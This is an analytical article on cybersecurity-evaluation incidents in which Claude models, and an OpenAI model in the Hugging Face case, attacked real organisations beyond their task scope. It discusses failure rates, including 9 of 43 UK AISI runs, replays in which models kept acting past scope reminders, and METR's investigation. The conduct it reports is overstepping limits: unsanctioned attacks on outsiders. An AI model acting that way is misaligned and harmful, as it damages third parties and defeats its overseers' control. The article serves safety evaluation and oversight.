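OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later replayed these incidents along with others.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found no other case of similar or greater severity.

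The four incidents involved seven runs. A useful failure rate would divide seven by the number of hacking tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. Dividing by the 481 million runs gives one in 69 million, which is meaningless as a failure rate because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system.

Seven runs are far fewer than 700 agents, but the agents in these runs worked alone. In four of the seven, separate copies of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company during the same test. Because these copies could not have influenced each other, they are better evidence of a repeatable failure than four agents from the message board. They still shared a prompt, and the company's name matched that of the exercise's fictional target, so the four runs provide little evidence about other tests.

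Anthropic's explanation of the incidents shifted toward the models. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it attributed them to both poor operational security and two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment still listed both model problems as causes and described further experiments.

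Anthropic replayed the Claude Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model gains a kind of momentum from its own recent actions. This may also help explain the Hugging Face attack, where a stream of messages from other agents could have added to the momentum, but nobody has tested that.

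Anthropic also simulated parts of the Hugging Face attack, and ran newer models through the simulated hacking test in which Mythos 5 had done severe harm about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did severe harm about 30% of the time. As before, this happened only after the models wrote that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate against real systems could be much lower.

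### Nine runs out of 43

A test by UK AISI provides the clearest rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 10–36%. UK AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, so a misconfigured network can't explain these failures. The rate comes from a hacking exercise with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it provides almost no evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary work, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

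These cases make it much more likely that the willingness to go beyond a hacking task is a systematic flaw in several recent models. Before them, someone could reasonably have blamed the Hugging Face attack on an unusual research model, a broken benchmark and a badly isolated repository. Models from a second developer have now attacked outsiders in other tests, in separate runs and without a message board. The cases do not strengthen the argument for large-scale coordination, because Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents and the recurring message boards are all from OpenAI.

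METR's work on Anthropic may add to this. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. These terms are closer to what METR had proposed than its six days at OpenAI were. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December.

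METR published a different assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. They call it relatively lightweight, and it provides no independent evidence about the incidents.

The new investigation could show whether Claude's behaviour extends beyond the four incidents and whether Anthropic has overlooked a cause in its training. It will not explain how OpenAI's internal model came to attack Hugging Face. Investigators could find that out only if OpenAI let them run the model and examine its training data.
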